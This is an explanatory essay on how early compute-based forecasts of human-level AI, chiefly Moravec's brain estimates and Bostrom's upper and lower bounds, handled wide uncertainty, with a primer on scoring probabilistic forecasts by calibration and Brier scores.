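# How early AI forecasts handled wide uncertainty, and how they turned out

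## What the forecasts predicted and how a wide range can be judged

Forecasts of human-level artificial intelligence are estimates of when machines will be able to do the intellectual work that people do. From the 1970s on, some researchers based theirs on computing power. They estimated how fast a computer would have to run to match a human brain, then used the rate at which computers were getting faster or cheaper to predict a year. Their estimates of the required speed differed by factors of a thousand or more, and they dealt with this in different ways. Some published one best estimate with a growth curve, some gave an upper and a lower bound, and some simply named a year in public. Others polled experts and reported the spread of the answers, and by 2020 some forecasts were whole probability distributions.

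By December 2026, enough of the predicted dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened. This comparison is easy to get wrong because people often mistake a forecast about computers for one about intelligence, and because a range of dates isn't right or wrong in the same way as a single date.

### Hardware, requirement, capability

Forecasting the date of human-level AI from computing power involves three separate quantities. The first is the supply of computing power, measured as the operations per second that the best machine can perform in a given year or that a fixed sum of money will buy. The second is the requirement, the amount of computing that human-level AI needs. Early forecasters took this from a brain-equivalence estimate, the number of operations per second they thought a computer would need to do what a human brain does. Later forecasters also considered training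 compute, the total number of operations used to create an AI model. The third is the date of a capability, when a machine can hold a conversation, drive a car or prove a theorem.

Price lists and speed tests show how much computing power is available, and testing a machine shows what it can do. How much computing power a task requires is much harder to observe, because a machine that does the task shows only that it had enough, and a better program might have needed far less.

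*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) combined the supply of computing, the amount needed to match the brain, and the capability of AI in one forecast. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, put the brain at 100 million MIPS (one MIPS is a million instructions per second). He extended the historical fall in the price of computing and concluded that computers suitable for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s. These steps cover only supply and requirement. The claim about capability rests on a premise in the abstract, that AI performance improves at the pace at which researchers get faster hardware, and a reader could reject that premise while accepting all of Moravec's arithmetic.

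In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) concluded that hardware equivalent to the brain would probably exist before the end of 2025, and perhaps as early as 2004. He treated software as a separate problem. He also distinguished between the world's best supercomputer and the machines available to AI researchers, which might be up to ten years behind. Whether his hardware forecast was right therefore depends on which machines are meant.

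### From orders of magnitude to years

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. A computer that performs 10^17 operations per second is three orders of magnitude, or a thousand times, faster than one that performs 10^14. Growth is exponential when a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so that a computer price trend with a doubling time of one year gives 2, 4, 8 and 16 times the computing per dollar after one, two, three and four years. To grow by a factor of ten takes 3.32 doublings, because 2 raised to the power 3.32 is about 10. Hence the conversion on which much of this history rests:

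shift in years = orders of magnitude × 3.32 × doubling time in years

If a forecaster underestimates the requirement tenfold, computing power must double about 3.3 more times to meet it. The hardware then arrives about 3.3 years later than predicted if computing power doubles every 12 months, or about 5 years later if it doubles every 18 months. Bostrom made the same calculation in a note, writing that another order of magnitude would "merely add three to five years" to the later of the two hardware dates. A thousandfold underestimate would delay the hardware by 10 to 15 years. People who disagreed enormously about the brain could therefore still roughly agree on the decade.

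The conversion holds only while growth is steady, and it was not. Moravec described a doubling time that had shrunk from 24 months after the Second World War to 18 months in the 1980s and about 12 months in the late 1990s. Bostrom thought Moore's law, the observation that chips double in density (and, loosely, in speed) every year or two, had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years. His caution was sensible. *Recent trend in the cost of computing* (AI Impacts, late 2017) found that computing per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years over the previous 25 years, but that the cheapest recent hardware was improving tenfold only every 10 to 16 years.

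Measurements also vary with the choice of hardware, as the table shows. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covered 470 graphics processors, the chips on which most AI now runs, released between 2006 and 2021, and found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. Epoch AI (2026) reports that performance per dollar grew 49% a year for the AI chips customers have bought since 2023, doubling about every 1.7 years.

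| Pace of growth | Doubling time | Years for a factor of ten | Years for a factor of a thousand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 12 months | 1 year | 3.3 | 10 |
| Doubling every 18 months | 1.5 years | 5.0 | 15 |
| AI chips bought since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 1.7 years | 5.8 | 17 |
| Graphics processors, 2006 to 2021 (Epoch AI) | 2.5 years | 8.2 | 25 |
| Cheapest hardware as of 2017 (AI Impacts) | 3.0 to 4.8 years | 10 to 16 | 30 to 48 |

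At the slowest of these rates, a thousandfold disagreement about the brain's computing power shifts the predicted arrival of the hardware by about a generation.

The conversion also treats hardware as the only obstacle. If sufficient hardware exists in 2010 but the necessary software doesn't exist until 2030, a tenfold error in the estimated hardware requirement changes the predicted hardware date by several years but doesn't affect when the capability arrives. The wait for hardware also depends on spending. When the trend is in price-performance (the computing speed that a fixed sum buys), a project with ten times the budget gets ten times the speed immediately, without waiting for hardware to improve.

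### Scoring a probability

A percentile forecast gives the years by which an event has, say, a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. If a forecaster answers 2025, 2045 and 2090, the event would fall inside the range whether it came in 2030 or 2080, so a single outcome can't show whether the stated chances were right. They can be judged over many such forecasts, by comparing them with how often the events happened by the years given.

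Calibration is the fit between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. When the forecaster gives a 10% to 90% range of years for each event, about 80% of the events fall inside their ranges. Sharpness is how narrow the ranges are. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) point out in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* that calibration depends on both the forecasts and the outcomes, while sharpness depends only on the forecasts. They prefer sharper forecasts, provided the forecasts stay calibrated.

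A simulation of 10,000 forecasts illustrated why a forecast should be narrow as well as calibrated. An ideal weather forecaster knows the current state of the atmosphere and each day gives a narrow range centred on it. A second forecaster knows only the long-run climate and gives the same wide range every day. For both, outcomes fell below the forecast's 10th percentile about 10% of the time, below the 50th about half the time, and so on. The two forecasters did equally well on this test of calibration, although the narrow forecast is more useful to someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast that human-level AI will arrive between 2000 and 2300 may likewise be calibrated but too wide to be useful.

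The Brier score rewards both qualities with one number. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a way of scoring rain forecasts that would not tempt forecasters at the US Weather Bureau to state something other than what they believed. In its usual modern form, the score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better: 0 is perfect, and 1 means complete certainty in the wrong answer every time. (Brier added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so the 1950 scores run from 0 to 2, double the modern ones.)

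In a hypothetical case, a forecaster gives the chance that a machine will do each of five things by a certain date, and the date passes.

| Task | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe a phone call | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Win a card tournament | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Fold a basket of laundry | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Drive a taxi for a day | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Write a hit song | 0.2 | 1 | 0.64 |

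The gaps add up to 1.19, and dividing by five gives a Brier score of 0.238. More than half of the total comes from the song. If no machine had written one, that row would have contributed 0.04 and the score would have been 0.118.

Someone who answers 50% to every question is off by 0.5 each time, whether or not the event happens, so they always score 0.5 squared, or 0.25. Our forecaster did only slightly better. If half the events happen, the person who always answers 50% is also calibrated, even without knowing anything about any of the events.

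Forecasters also gain nothing by shading their answers. If the true chance of an event is q and the forecaster states p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The forecaster can't control the first term, and the second is smallest when p equals q.

Real scores are often worse than one might expect. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports an average score of 0.217 for 743 predictions that staff at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, made about the results of their own grants. The predictions were reasonably well calibrated, except for those made with more than 90% confidence, of which only slightly more than half came true. Scores on different sets of questions are also hard to compare, because a person who answers only easy questions will look skilful.

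All this requires resolution, which means deciding whether a forecast event happened by its date. (Statisticians also use the word for a forecaster's ability to tell apart events that will and will not happen.) This decision can be impossible for old forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, cites a 1964 prediction that by 2000 automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and asks whether a machine that only does well on IQ tests would count, or one that beats people at chess. Forecasters in the long-range exercises that Muehlhauser examined also seldom put a number on their confidence, so their calibration usually can't be measured.

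### One event, and events still to come

If a forecaster gave an event a 10% chance of happening by 2025 and it happened in 2024, the forecaster may have been badly wrong, or this may have been one of the one-in-ten cases. A single outcome can't show which. It favours a forecaster who said 40% over one who said 4%, but it provides almost no evidence of whether either is calibrated.

In *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*, Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated how many elections it would take to distinguish a forecaster who picks the winner 75% of the time from a pundit who flips a coin. After one election, the forecaster has a 37.5% chance of being ahead and a 12.5% chance of being behind; otherwise they are tied. It takes 24 elections, or 96 years, before the forecaster has a 95% chance of having the better record. If the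 forecaster is right only 55% of the time, it takes 559 elections.

Splitting the question into many smaller ones helps less in judging a forecast when their results are correlated. Grimmer and colleagues considered the election results in separate states, which tend to differ from forecasts in the same direction in the same year. If N results in one year have a correlation ρ with one another, the variance of the measured accuracy is proportional to (1 − ρ)/N + ρ, which never falls below ρ, however large N is. With 30 results and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to about 0.32, so the 30 results carry roughly as much information as three independent ones. The same applies to lists of AI milestones, such as those in the 2016 survey of researchers, because one unexpectedly good method can bring many milestones forward together, and a forecaster who didn't anticipate the method will be wrong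 about all of them.

Scoring only the events that have happened, and leaving out forecasts whose dates have not yet come, can make a good forecaster look too cautious. Lehmann (2025) explains this in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*. Elections happen on a known day, but earthquakes and technical breakthroughs can come at any time, and the ones we have seen so far include too many that came early. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 independent tasks a 20% chance of being done by machines by 2026 and a 50% chance by 2045. By the end of 2026, machines can do about twenty of them. Anyone who looks only at those twenty will see tasks done about two decades before the forecaster's 50% date and call the forecaster far too cautious, even though the 20% was right across all hundred.

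Lehmann simulated 100,000 events and a forecaster who knew every probability exactly. Whenever Lehmann took the sample before the last due date, the forecaster appeared to have set the probabilities too low. The same effect occurs in real data from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. Only 35 of 2,018 resolved events had a due date still in the future, but including them raised the observed frequency of events by about 1.5 percentage points relative to the forecasts. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) warns against a related mistake, sorting forecasts by what happened. The sound procedure is to group forecasts by their stated probability and then count the outcomes in each group.

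People who expect to be scored when the event occurs may also shift their forecasts. Hoga and Lehmann (2026), in *Time preference effects in forecasting*, prove that such a forecaster, if they prefer earlier rewards, does best by overstating the chance of an early date. In their simplest model, someone who believes an event has a 40% chance of happening, split evenly between two periods, and who values an early reward 1.5 times as much as a late one, should state about 45%. They found strong evidence of this behaviour in tournament data. It probably matters less for the early AI forecasts because, as Muehlhauser notes of long-range exercises in general, there was often no plan to check them.

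Lehmann's remedy for the bias in scoring is to keep only forecasts whose due date has passed, whether or not the event happened. An answer of "50% by 2060" will stay open for another 34 years unless the event happens first. But if the same person also gave a 10% chance by 2025, that part of the answer can be scored now. Lehmann prefers forecasts that spread the probability over every year, because they give the chance of the event by today's date and so can be scored at any time.

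## Moravec's brain estimates, 1974 to 1998

Hans Moravec estimated the computing power of the human brain at 1 million MIPS in 1974, 10 million in *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988), a book on the future of robots, and 100 million in 1998. Each publication led with a single number. Over the same period, his predicted dates moved by decades, mostly because he changed his mind about how much anyone would spend on AI.

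### A million PDP-10s

In the early 1970s Moravec was at Stanford's AI laboratory, trying to make a computer judge distances from pairs of camera images. The laboratory's PDP-10, a mainframe that ran at just under 1 MIPS, was far too slow to do this in real time. His adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence and the field needed only theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he compared the switching operations in a brain with those in computer circuits and estimated the brain's speed at about 10^12 operations per second, a million times that of the computers around him.

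*The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (Moravec, 1976) derives the same millionfold gap in two ways, one of them based on vision. The optic nerve has a million fibres, and the eye handles about ten images a second. Moravec took the visual cortex to be a thousand times as deep as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation, such as sharpening an image's contrast. The visual system would then perform 1,000 operations on each image, or 10,000 a second. A PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one operation, which made it 1.6 million times too slow. Moravec divided this by ten, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of a picture, and rounded the result to 100,000 PDP-10s for vision alone.

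The other derivation is based on the number of neurons. If 40 billion neurons can each switch on or off a thousand times a second, the brain generates up to 40 trillion bits of information a second, compared with about 8.5 million for the PDP-10. The ratio is 4.7 million, which Moravec described as about a million. Because the visual cortex is roughly a tenth of the brain, he thought the two results agreed. They do, within rounding, but the tenfold deduction for vision was a guess, and without it the first method would have given 16 million.

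McCarthy replied within weeks, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more processing power, but he thought existing computers could achieve it if programmed well enough. He also used Moravec's figures to argue that if brute force could solve vision, someone should be able to demonstrate it slowly on an existing machine. At 1,000 operations of 160 seconds each, a PDP-10 could process one picture completely in 160,000 seconds, a little under two days, and a newer model could do it in about nine hours. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

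This is a good objection, since a slow computer with enough memory can run any program that a fast one can. Moravec's best answer, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976, revised 1978), is that slow hardware limits what a researcher has time to test. His program for steering a vehicle by camera took several minutes per image, and he often had to process tens of images before he could tell whether a change had helped. An idea that slowed the program by another factor of ten or a hundred would have taken days or weeks to test, so he could not try it. On this view, faster hardware lets people find the missing ideas sooner. All of Moravec's later dates for intelligent machines assume something like this.

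### From the retina to the whole brain

In the mid-1980s Moravec redid the calculation, starting from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina was one of the best understood parts of any nervous system, and robot vision programs already did something similar. Moravec's 1998 version runs as follows.

The human retina has about 100 million neurons, and its output leaves through a million fibres. Each fibre reports on one patch of the image, signalling a difference in brightness across space (an edge) or over time (a movement). That makes a million detections per image. A robot vision program needed about 100 computer instructions for each, and the retina processes about ten images a second:

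1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 per second = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS

The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 operations per second

The method measures what a piece of tissue accomplishes, regardless of how it does so. This helped Moravec answer his critics in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson and others, 1998). Paul Hughes argued that microtubules, tiny structures inside each neuron, might also compute, which would raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec answered that he had started from the output of the whole retina, so his figure already included any contribution from microtubules, unless the retina produced results that nobody yet suspected.

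Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS, assumed very efficient programs that reproduce the combined effect of groups of about a thousand neurons. Simulating the neurons themselves would probably take more computing power. Shared among 100 billion neurons, the estimate comes to 1,000 instructions per neuron per second, and Moravec thought this was probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can fire a thousand precisely timed pulses in a second. No one knew whether such efficient programs could be written for parts of the brain that do more than detect edges.

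The inputs were also rough. In 1998 Moravec described the retina as half a millimetre thick and less than a centimetre square, and allowed 100 instructions per detection. *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) described it as a tenth of a millimetre thick and two centimetres wide, and allowed "a few hundred" instructions per detection. The total for the brain remained close to 100 million MIPS. By then he called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation".

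### Deep Blue and the brain's memory

Moravec checked his brain estimate against chess. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue matched an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, one-thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess at one-thirtieth efficiency, and he took the fact that the two played almost equally well as support for the estimate.

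However, nobody had measured Kasparov's efficiency. The same argument would have required an efficiency of about a third if the brain estimate had been 10^13, or about one part in 3,000 if it had been 10^16. Nothing known about chess players in 1998 seems to rule out either efficiency, so Deep Blue provides very little evidence for 10^14 in particular.

The other check used memory. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the junctions between neurons. If each stores one byte, the brain holds 10^14 bytes, or 100 million megabytes. For decades, computers had been built with about one megabyte of memory per MIPS of speed. At that ratio, 100 million megabytes corresponds to 100 million MIPS, the same as the estimate from the retina.

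The figure of one byte per synapse was an assumption, although the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, another of the commentators, thought that experience with models of neurons supported it. The ratio of one megabyte per MIPS reflects what computer buyers find convenient. A machine with that ratio takes about a second to run through its memory, and people like to work at that pace. There is no strong reason to expect the same ratio in a brain. Moravec himself mentioned exceptions among machines, such as video processors, which have many MIPS for each megabyte, and time-lapse security cameras, which have many megabytes for each MIPS.

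### Neurons or volume

In 2004, Moravec explained why his estimate had risen from 10^13 to 10^14. He had scaled up from the retina by number of neurons for *Mind Children*, but by volume for the 1998 estimate, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. He used the same figure for the retina both times, 10^9 operations per second, so the change in scaling method accounts for the whole tenfold increase.

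The choice between scaling by neuron count and scaling by volume could have mattered even more. In 1998 Moravec gave the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000. Scaling by that ratio gives 10^12, one hundredth of the estimate from volume.

| How the estimate scales up | Size of the brain relative to the retina | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron count, with the 1998 figures | 1,000 | 10^12 |
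| Neuron count, as in *Mind Children* | 10,000 (implied) | 10^13 |
| Volume, 1998 | 100,000 | 10^14 |
| Sandberg's count of signals in the cortex | Not used | 10^16 |

Sandberg thought that differences in tissue structure made volume a bad guide. He wrote that the brain had 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so Moravec's total might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But this multiple is smaller than Moravec's, so using it would lower the total. Sandberg also made a separate estimate that was higher than Moravec's. He divided the cortex into about 10^8 columns of roughly 100 neurons, connected each column to 1% of the others to get 10^14 links, and assumed 100 spikes a second along each link. Counting one instruction per spike gives 10^16 operations per second.

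Moravec defended using volume by arguing that two small neurons use as much energy and material as one neuron twice the size, so natural selection should favour the most computing per unit of volume, whatever the number of cells. He rejected counts of spikes because the same number of switching events can produce very different amounts of useful computation. He accepted that the retina might be unusual. It has to be thin and transparent, and vision is so important that evolution may have packed the retina more densely than other tissue, which would make 10^14 too high. But evolution may instead have found better designs in the rest of the brain, where transparency was not needed, which would make 10^14 too low.

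Moravec put no numbers on either possibility, although the estimates in the table could have given him a range. They differ by a factor of 10,000, equal to 13 years of hardware progress if computing power doubles every year, or 20 years if it doubles every 18 months. Nick Bostrom used Moravec's estimate in the same year, alongside a higher figure.

### Dates that depend on the price

In *Mind Children*, Moravec gave different dates for computers at different prices. He predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would reach the necessary 10^13 operations per second before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. For the price to fall by a factor of 10,000 in twenty years, it must halve every 18 months, the pace Moravec reported for the 1980s.

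The 2010 and 2030 dates both assume that 10^13 is exactly right, so the gap between them isn't a margin of error. If the brain needed ten times as much computing power, both dates would be five years later at that pace, and the gap would stay the same.

Moravec's forecasts depended on how much he expected someone to spend on the machine, and he lowered that amount sharply between 1974 and the mid-1980s. In 1974, by his own account, he imagined a project on the scale of the Apollo moon landings that would connect a million microprocessors within about ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the decade he no longer expected an AI Apollo, but thought an effort like that of the nuclear weapons laboratories could produce a suitable supercomputer in about 20 years. By the mid-1980s he thought even this was unlikely. He then estimated that the machine would cost $10,000 by 2020 or 2030.

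Between 1974 and the mid-1980s, Moravec's forecast date moved roughly 40 years later. The tenfold rise in his brain estimate accounts for about five of those years, if the price of computing halves every 18 months. Going from a budget of, say, $3 billion to one of $10,000 takes about 18 halvings, or 27 years. His doubts about funding therefore delayed the forecast far more than his doubts about the brain.

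In the 1976 paper, Moravec was more optimistic about prices. He expected the cost of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years, as microprocessors spread into cars and household appliances, and tenfold in the five years after that, so that $1 million would buy human equivalence by about 1986. But in 1990, according to his later paper, a low-end personal computer with 1 MIPS still cost $1,000. Spending $1 million on such machines would have bought a thousandth of the computing power he had predicted for 1986.

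In 1998 Moravec raised his brain estimate tenfold but still expected a $1,000 machine to match it by about 2030. His extended plot of computing power per dollar, shown in *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998), covered 150 machines from 1900 to 1997, and the new data shortened his estimate of the doubling time to a year. The faster trend offset the higher requirement, so the forecast date alone did not show that either had changed.

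Moravec kept the $1,000 threshold because he saw no reason to tie up a rare $20 million supercomputer to make one artificial human when millions of real ones were available. The largest machines of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of his estimate, and he expected the largest machines of 2008 to exceed it. The commentator David Villa thought such a machine would be worth buying, either to prove that human-level AI was possible or because slightly more money might take it beyond human level, after which it could help to improve itself. Moravec replied that it would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars and that hardly anyone with money thought AI important enough.

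Moravec's own paper contains a better argument for the expensive machine. Unlike animals, robots can copy what they have learned. Moravec imagined big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, which would learn from large collections of examples and pass the results to huge numbers of modest machines. The maker could then spread the cost of the big computers over every copy sold. Only running the program would have to be cheap, and the computing power needed to create it could become available at a different date. Moravec did not include this in his forecast.

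The forecast also assumed general-purpose computers. Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, guessed that reprogrammable chips could reproduce Deep Blue's 256 chess evaluators for under $6,000 and could then do other work. If he was right, the hardware for human-level AI was already affordable. Moravec agreed that special hardware was sometimes worthwhile, and mentioned the graphics hardware then appearing in computers. He suspected that the advantage would be brief, but graphics processors have kept theirs.

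### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

General computing power grew about 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but AI had not come far, and many of Moravec's colleagues therefore expected human-level machines to take centuries. Moravec argued that AI programs never ran on the faster computers. By his account, AI researchers used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations later in that decade. As computers became cheaper, AI groups multiplied and bought cheaper ones, so each program still had about 1 MIPS, which Moravec compared to the brainpower of an insect.

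After 1990, researchers could save little by buying cheaper machines, so the power available to a single program grew, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998. In those years computers began to read text and recognise speech, and robot vehicles drove across country. Moravec compared this with chess, where computer companies had lent programmers their best machines throughout the slow decades and programs had improved from hopeless to world champion.

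The economist Robin Hanson was not convinced by these examples. He said researchers had long avoided chess, speech and vision because those fields seemed to need so much computing. Many of them chose problems that seemed to depend on how much a program knew, and Hanson saw no particular reason why faster machines should help with those. Moravec answered that human intuition is mostly unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second as well as terabytes of knowledge. Hanson asked whether collecting that knowledge would speed up at the same rate as the hardware. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but maintained that under current circumstances computing power was "the pacing factor for AI". He based this largely on the progress of the robots around him.

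Hanson also asked whose computer counted. If progress depended on the typical researcher's machine, dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest would speed it up. Moravec calculated that giving the equipment of 99% of AI sites to the other 1% would provide a hundredfold increase, a gain of about seven years, but thought the political reaction would cut funding by 90%. He had also found supercomputers disappointing. His mapping program never ran at more than about 40 MIPS on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, which was equivalent to two of the workstations on his desk.

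Moravec then wrote down a small model in which a researcher and a workstation each cost $100,000 a year, the workstation starts at 100 MIPS, computing power per dollar doubles every year, and full AI needs 100 million MIPS. With 1,000 researchers, the workstation is powerful enough in year 20. If half the researchers leave and their money goes to computing for the rest, AI comes in year 19. With 125 researchers, it comes in year 17. Ten researchers with a $10 million supercomputer each would have the hardware by year 14, but he doubted that ten people could make all the necessary discoveries in time.

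Hanson had questioned whether AI would arrive as soon as the hardware did, but the model assumes that it will, provided that researchers keep up. Hanson replied that the model still needed a rule for how many successful experiments a given number of people and machines would produce. Unless each researcher got less done as more worked at once, the best plan would be to stop all research until the hardware became cheap enough, then hire millions of researchers that day.

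Wlodzislaw Duch, who worked on neural networks, objected more broadly that speed was only one necessary condition. The "fifth generation" AI project, he noted, had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make per second but had achieved little. Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is a thousand times smaller than a person's, and he estimated that the computers used in AI had been a hundred million times too weak. If his estimate was anywhere near right, the lack of computing power is a fair explanation of why early AI failed, but it doesn't show that AI would succeed once computers were powerful enough.

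### Did Moravec predict human-level AI for 2010?

Moravec became the first example in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021), an essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, argues with imaginary versions of past forecasters. The imaginary Moravec of 1988 announces that *Mind Children* projects strong AI for about 2010, when supercomputers will reach 10^13 operations per second. He adds that even two tenfold errors in the same direction would shift the date by only about seven years. (This is right if computing power doubles every year. At the 18-month pace of the 1980s, it would be ten years.)

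The AI researcher Paul Christiano called this a misreading. He read the book as predicting something like 2010 to 2030, with broad error bars. Others pointed to page 68, where Moravec wrote of human equivalence in 40 years, which would be 2028.

The 2010 date in *Mind Children* is for the $10 million supercomputer, in a sentence about hardware. The 40 years seem to refer to human-equivalent computing power in a personal computer. Moravec's forecast for intelligent machines is longer. In the book's first sentence, which Kirkus Reviews quoted in 1988, he predicts that "robots with human intelligence will be common within fifty years", or by about 2038. In a later passage, he describes the robot that will work alongside people in half a century, with far better reasoning than a human's and comparable perception and movement.

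Moravec had once given 2010 as a date for intelligent machines in a different text, *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978), using an argument that did not depend on the speed of the brain. He divided the evolution of intelligence into three stages of about 300 million years each, from the first neurons to worms, from worms to early vertebrates, and from early vertebrates to humans. He put technology at electronic switching by 1920, computers by 1950 and what he called semi-intelligent machines by 1980. At 30 years per stage, "truly smart machines" would arrive by 2010.

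| Written | Brain estimate (operations per second) | When the hardware would exist | When machines would match people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974, as Moravec recalled it | 10^12 | About 1984, for a few billion dollars | No separate date |
| 1976 | About 10^12 | About 1986, for $1 million | Perhaps by the 1980s |
| 1978 | About 10^12 | By 2000, for $10 million | 2010 |
| 1988 | 10^13 | Before 2010, for $10 million; by 2030, for $1,000 | About 2038 |
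| 1998 | 10^14 | Before 2030, for $1,000 | About 2020, or by mid-century |

The last row has two dates because Moravec gave both within a few months. In the 1998 paper, he expected machines to overtake the last human skills "within another half century", but he said in his reply to Villa that he was working patiently "towards AI around 2020". In *Rise of the Robots*, an article for a wider audience, he expected robots with 100 trillion instructions per second to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050, about two decades after the hardware was due to become cheap.

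In 2004, Moravec recalled that *Mind Children* had predicted a $10,000 machine by 2020 or 2030. The book predicted a $1,000 machine by 2030. Both are forecasts about hardware, and they are compatible. If prices halve every 18 months, a machine that costs $1,000 in 2030 would have cost $10,000 in about 2025.

Yudkowsky's reading has some merit. Moravec believed that AI advanced with the computers available to researchers, so anyone who expected them to get a $10 million supercomputer in 2010 could reasonably have inferred that human-level AI would follow soon afterwards. But Moravec himself expected that researchers would have to wait for cheaper machines.

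Yudkowsky's main criticism doesn't depend on the year. He treats the arrival of AI as the result of three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about cognition and algorithms, and how much computing power AI requires at a given level of knowledge. Moravec had a graph of available computing power. He expected knowledge to come from trial and error on faster machines, the assumption Hanson had asked him to defend. His one estimate of the computing power AI requires came from a brain, and a designer who understood intelligence well might need much less.

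## Upper and lower bounds on brain compute, 1997 to 2020

In 1997, Bostrom took Moravec's single estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^14 operations per second, as a lower bound and calculated an upper bound about a thousand times higher. He combined these bounds with two guesses about the pace of hardware progress to get a range of dates. Later researchers considered copying the brain in finer detail, and some of their ranges were far wider than his.

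### Two bounds and four dates

The upper bound comes from multiplying four numbers. Bostrom took the brain to have 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each. He supposed that signals cross each synapse 100 times a second on average, and that each signal carries about 5 bits of information:

10^11 neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10^17 bits per second

He rounded this to 10^17 and counted each bit as one operation. A computer of that speed could simulate every neuron individually. He thought the true requirement could not be much higher but might be much lower, because the brain seems very redundant. Large pools of neurons often have to fire together before a signal stands out from the noise.

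Moravec scaled his figure up from the retina and assumed that efficient code could replace groups of about 1,000 neurons, so the figure leaves out those neurons' redundancy. Bostrom saw no reason to think the cortex was less redundant than the retina. If anything, he expected it to be more redundant, because evolution and learning have presumably optimised a low-level task like finding edges more thoroughly than abstract thought.

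The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. Bostrom assumed that speeds would double every 12 or 18 months. The table repeats his calculation, with the upper bound both rounded and unrounded.

| Requirement (operations per second) | Doublings from 1.5 × 10^12 | Date if speed doubles every 12 months | Date if speed doubles every 18 months | Bostrom's dates |
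|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 | 2004 and 2008 |
| 10^17 | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 | 2015 and 2024 |
| 2.5 × 10^17 | 17.3 | 2015 | 2024 | 2015 and 2024 |

He evidently used the unrounded product for the upper bound. His 2008 is a year later than his own inputs give.

The choice of doubling time moves the lower bound's date by about three years and the upper bound's by eight or nine, so an error in the growth rate shifts the date more when the target is more distant. Bostrom also checked whether memory might be the limiting factor. Computers had long had about one byte of memory for each operation per second, while a synapse handles perhaps 100 signals a second and stores roughly one byte. He concluded that sufficient speed would be harder to achieve than sufficient memory.

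In the version of 10 December 1997, Bostrom (1997) wrote that he could not be completely sure the true value lay between his two bounds, because very advanced optimisation might bring it below 10^14. He dropped that caveat from the 1998 revision but kept the point about optimisation. He also noted that researchers might have to study a complete simulated brain before they could learn to replace groups of neurons. They would then need the larger computer first, and the lower bound's dates of 2004 to 2008 would have no bearing on when the first human-level AI arrived.

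### What another factor of ten costs

A neuron's response can depend on the exact timing of its inputs. Bostrom had assumed a simulation accurate to ten milliseconds, and he calculated that accuracy to one millisecond would need ten times the computing power. In December 1997 he told readers who thought the greater accuracy necessary to add three years to the later dates. The revised paper says three to five years. He did not change his estimate, because he suspected that the other figures he had used were too high.

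The reassurance depends on growth staying steady, which he doubted. He thought nobody could use Moore's law as evidence about the years after 2012, yet both dates for the upper bound fall after that year. In a postscript of August 2000, he proposed tracking how much computing power a fixed sum, such as $100 million, would buy. At the pace Epoch AI measured for graphics processors, one doubling every 2.5 years, that amount would take about eight years to grow tenfold.

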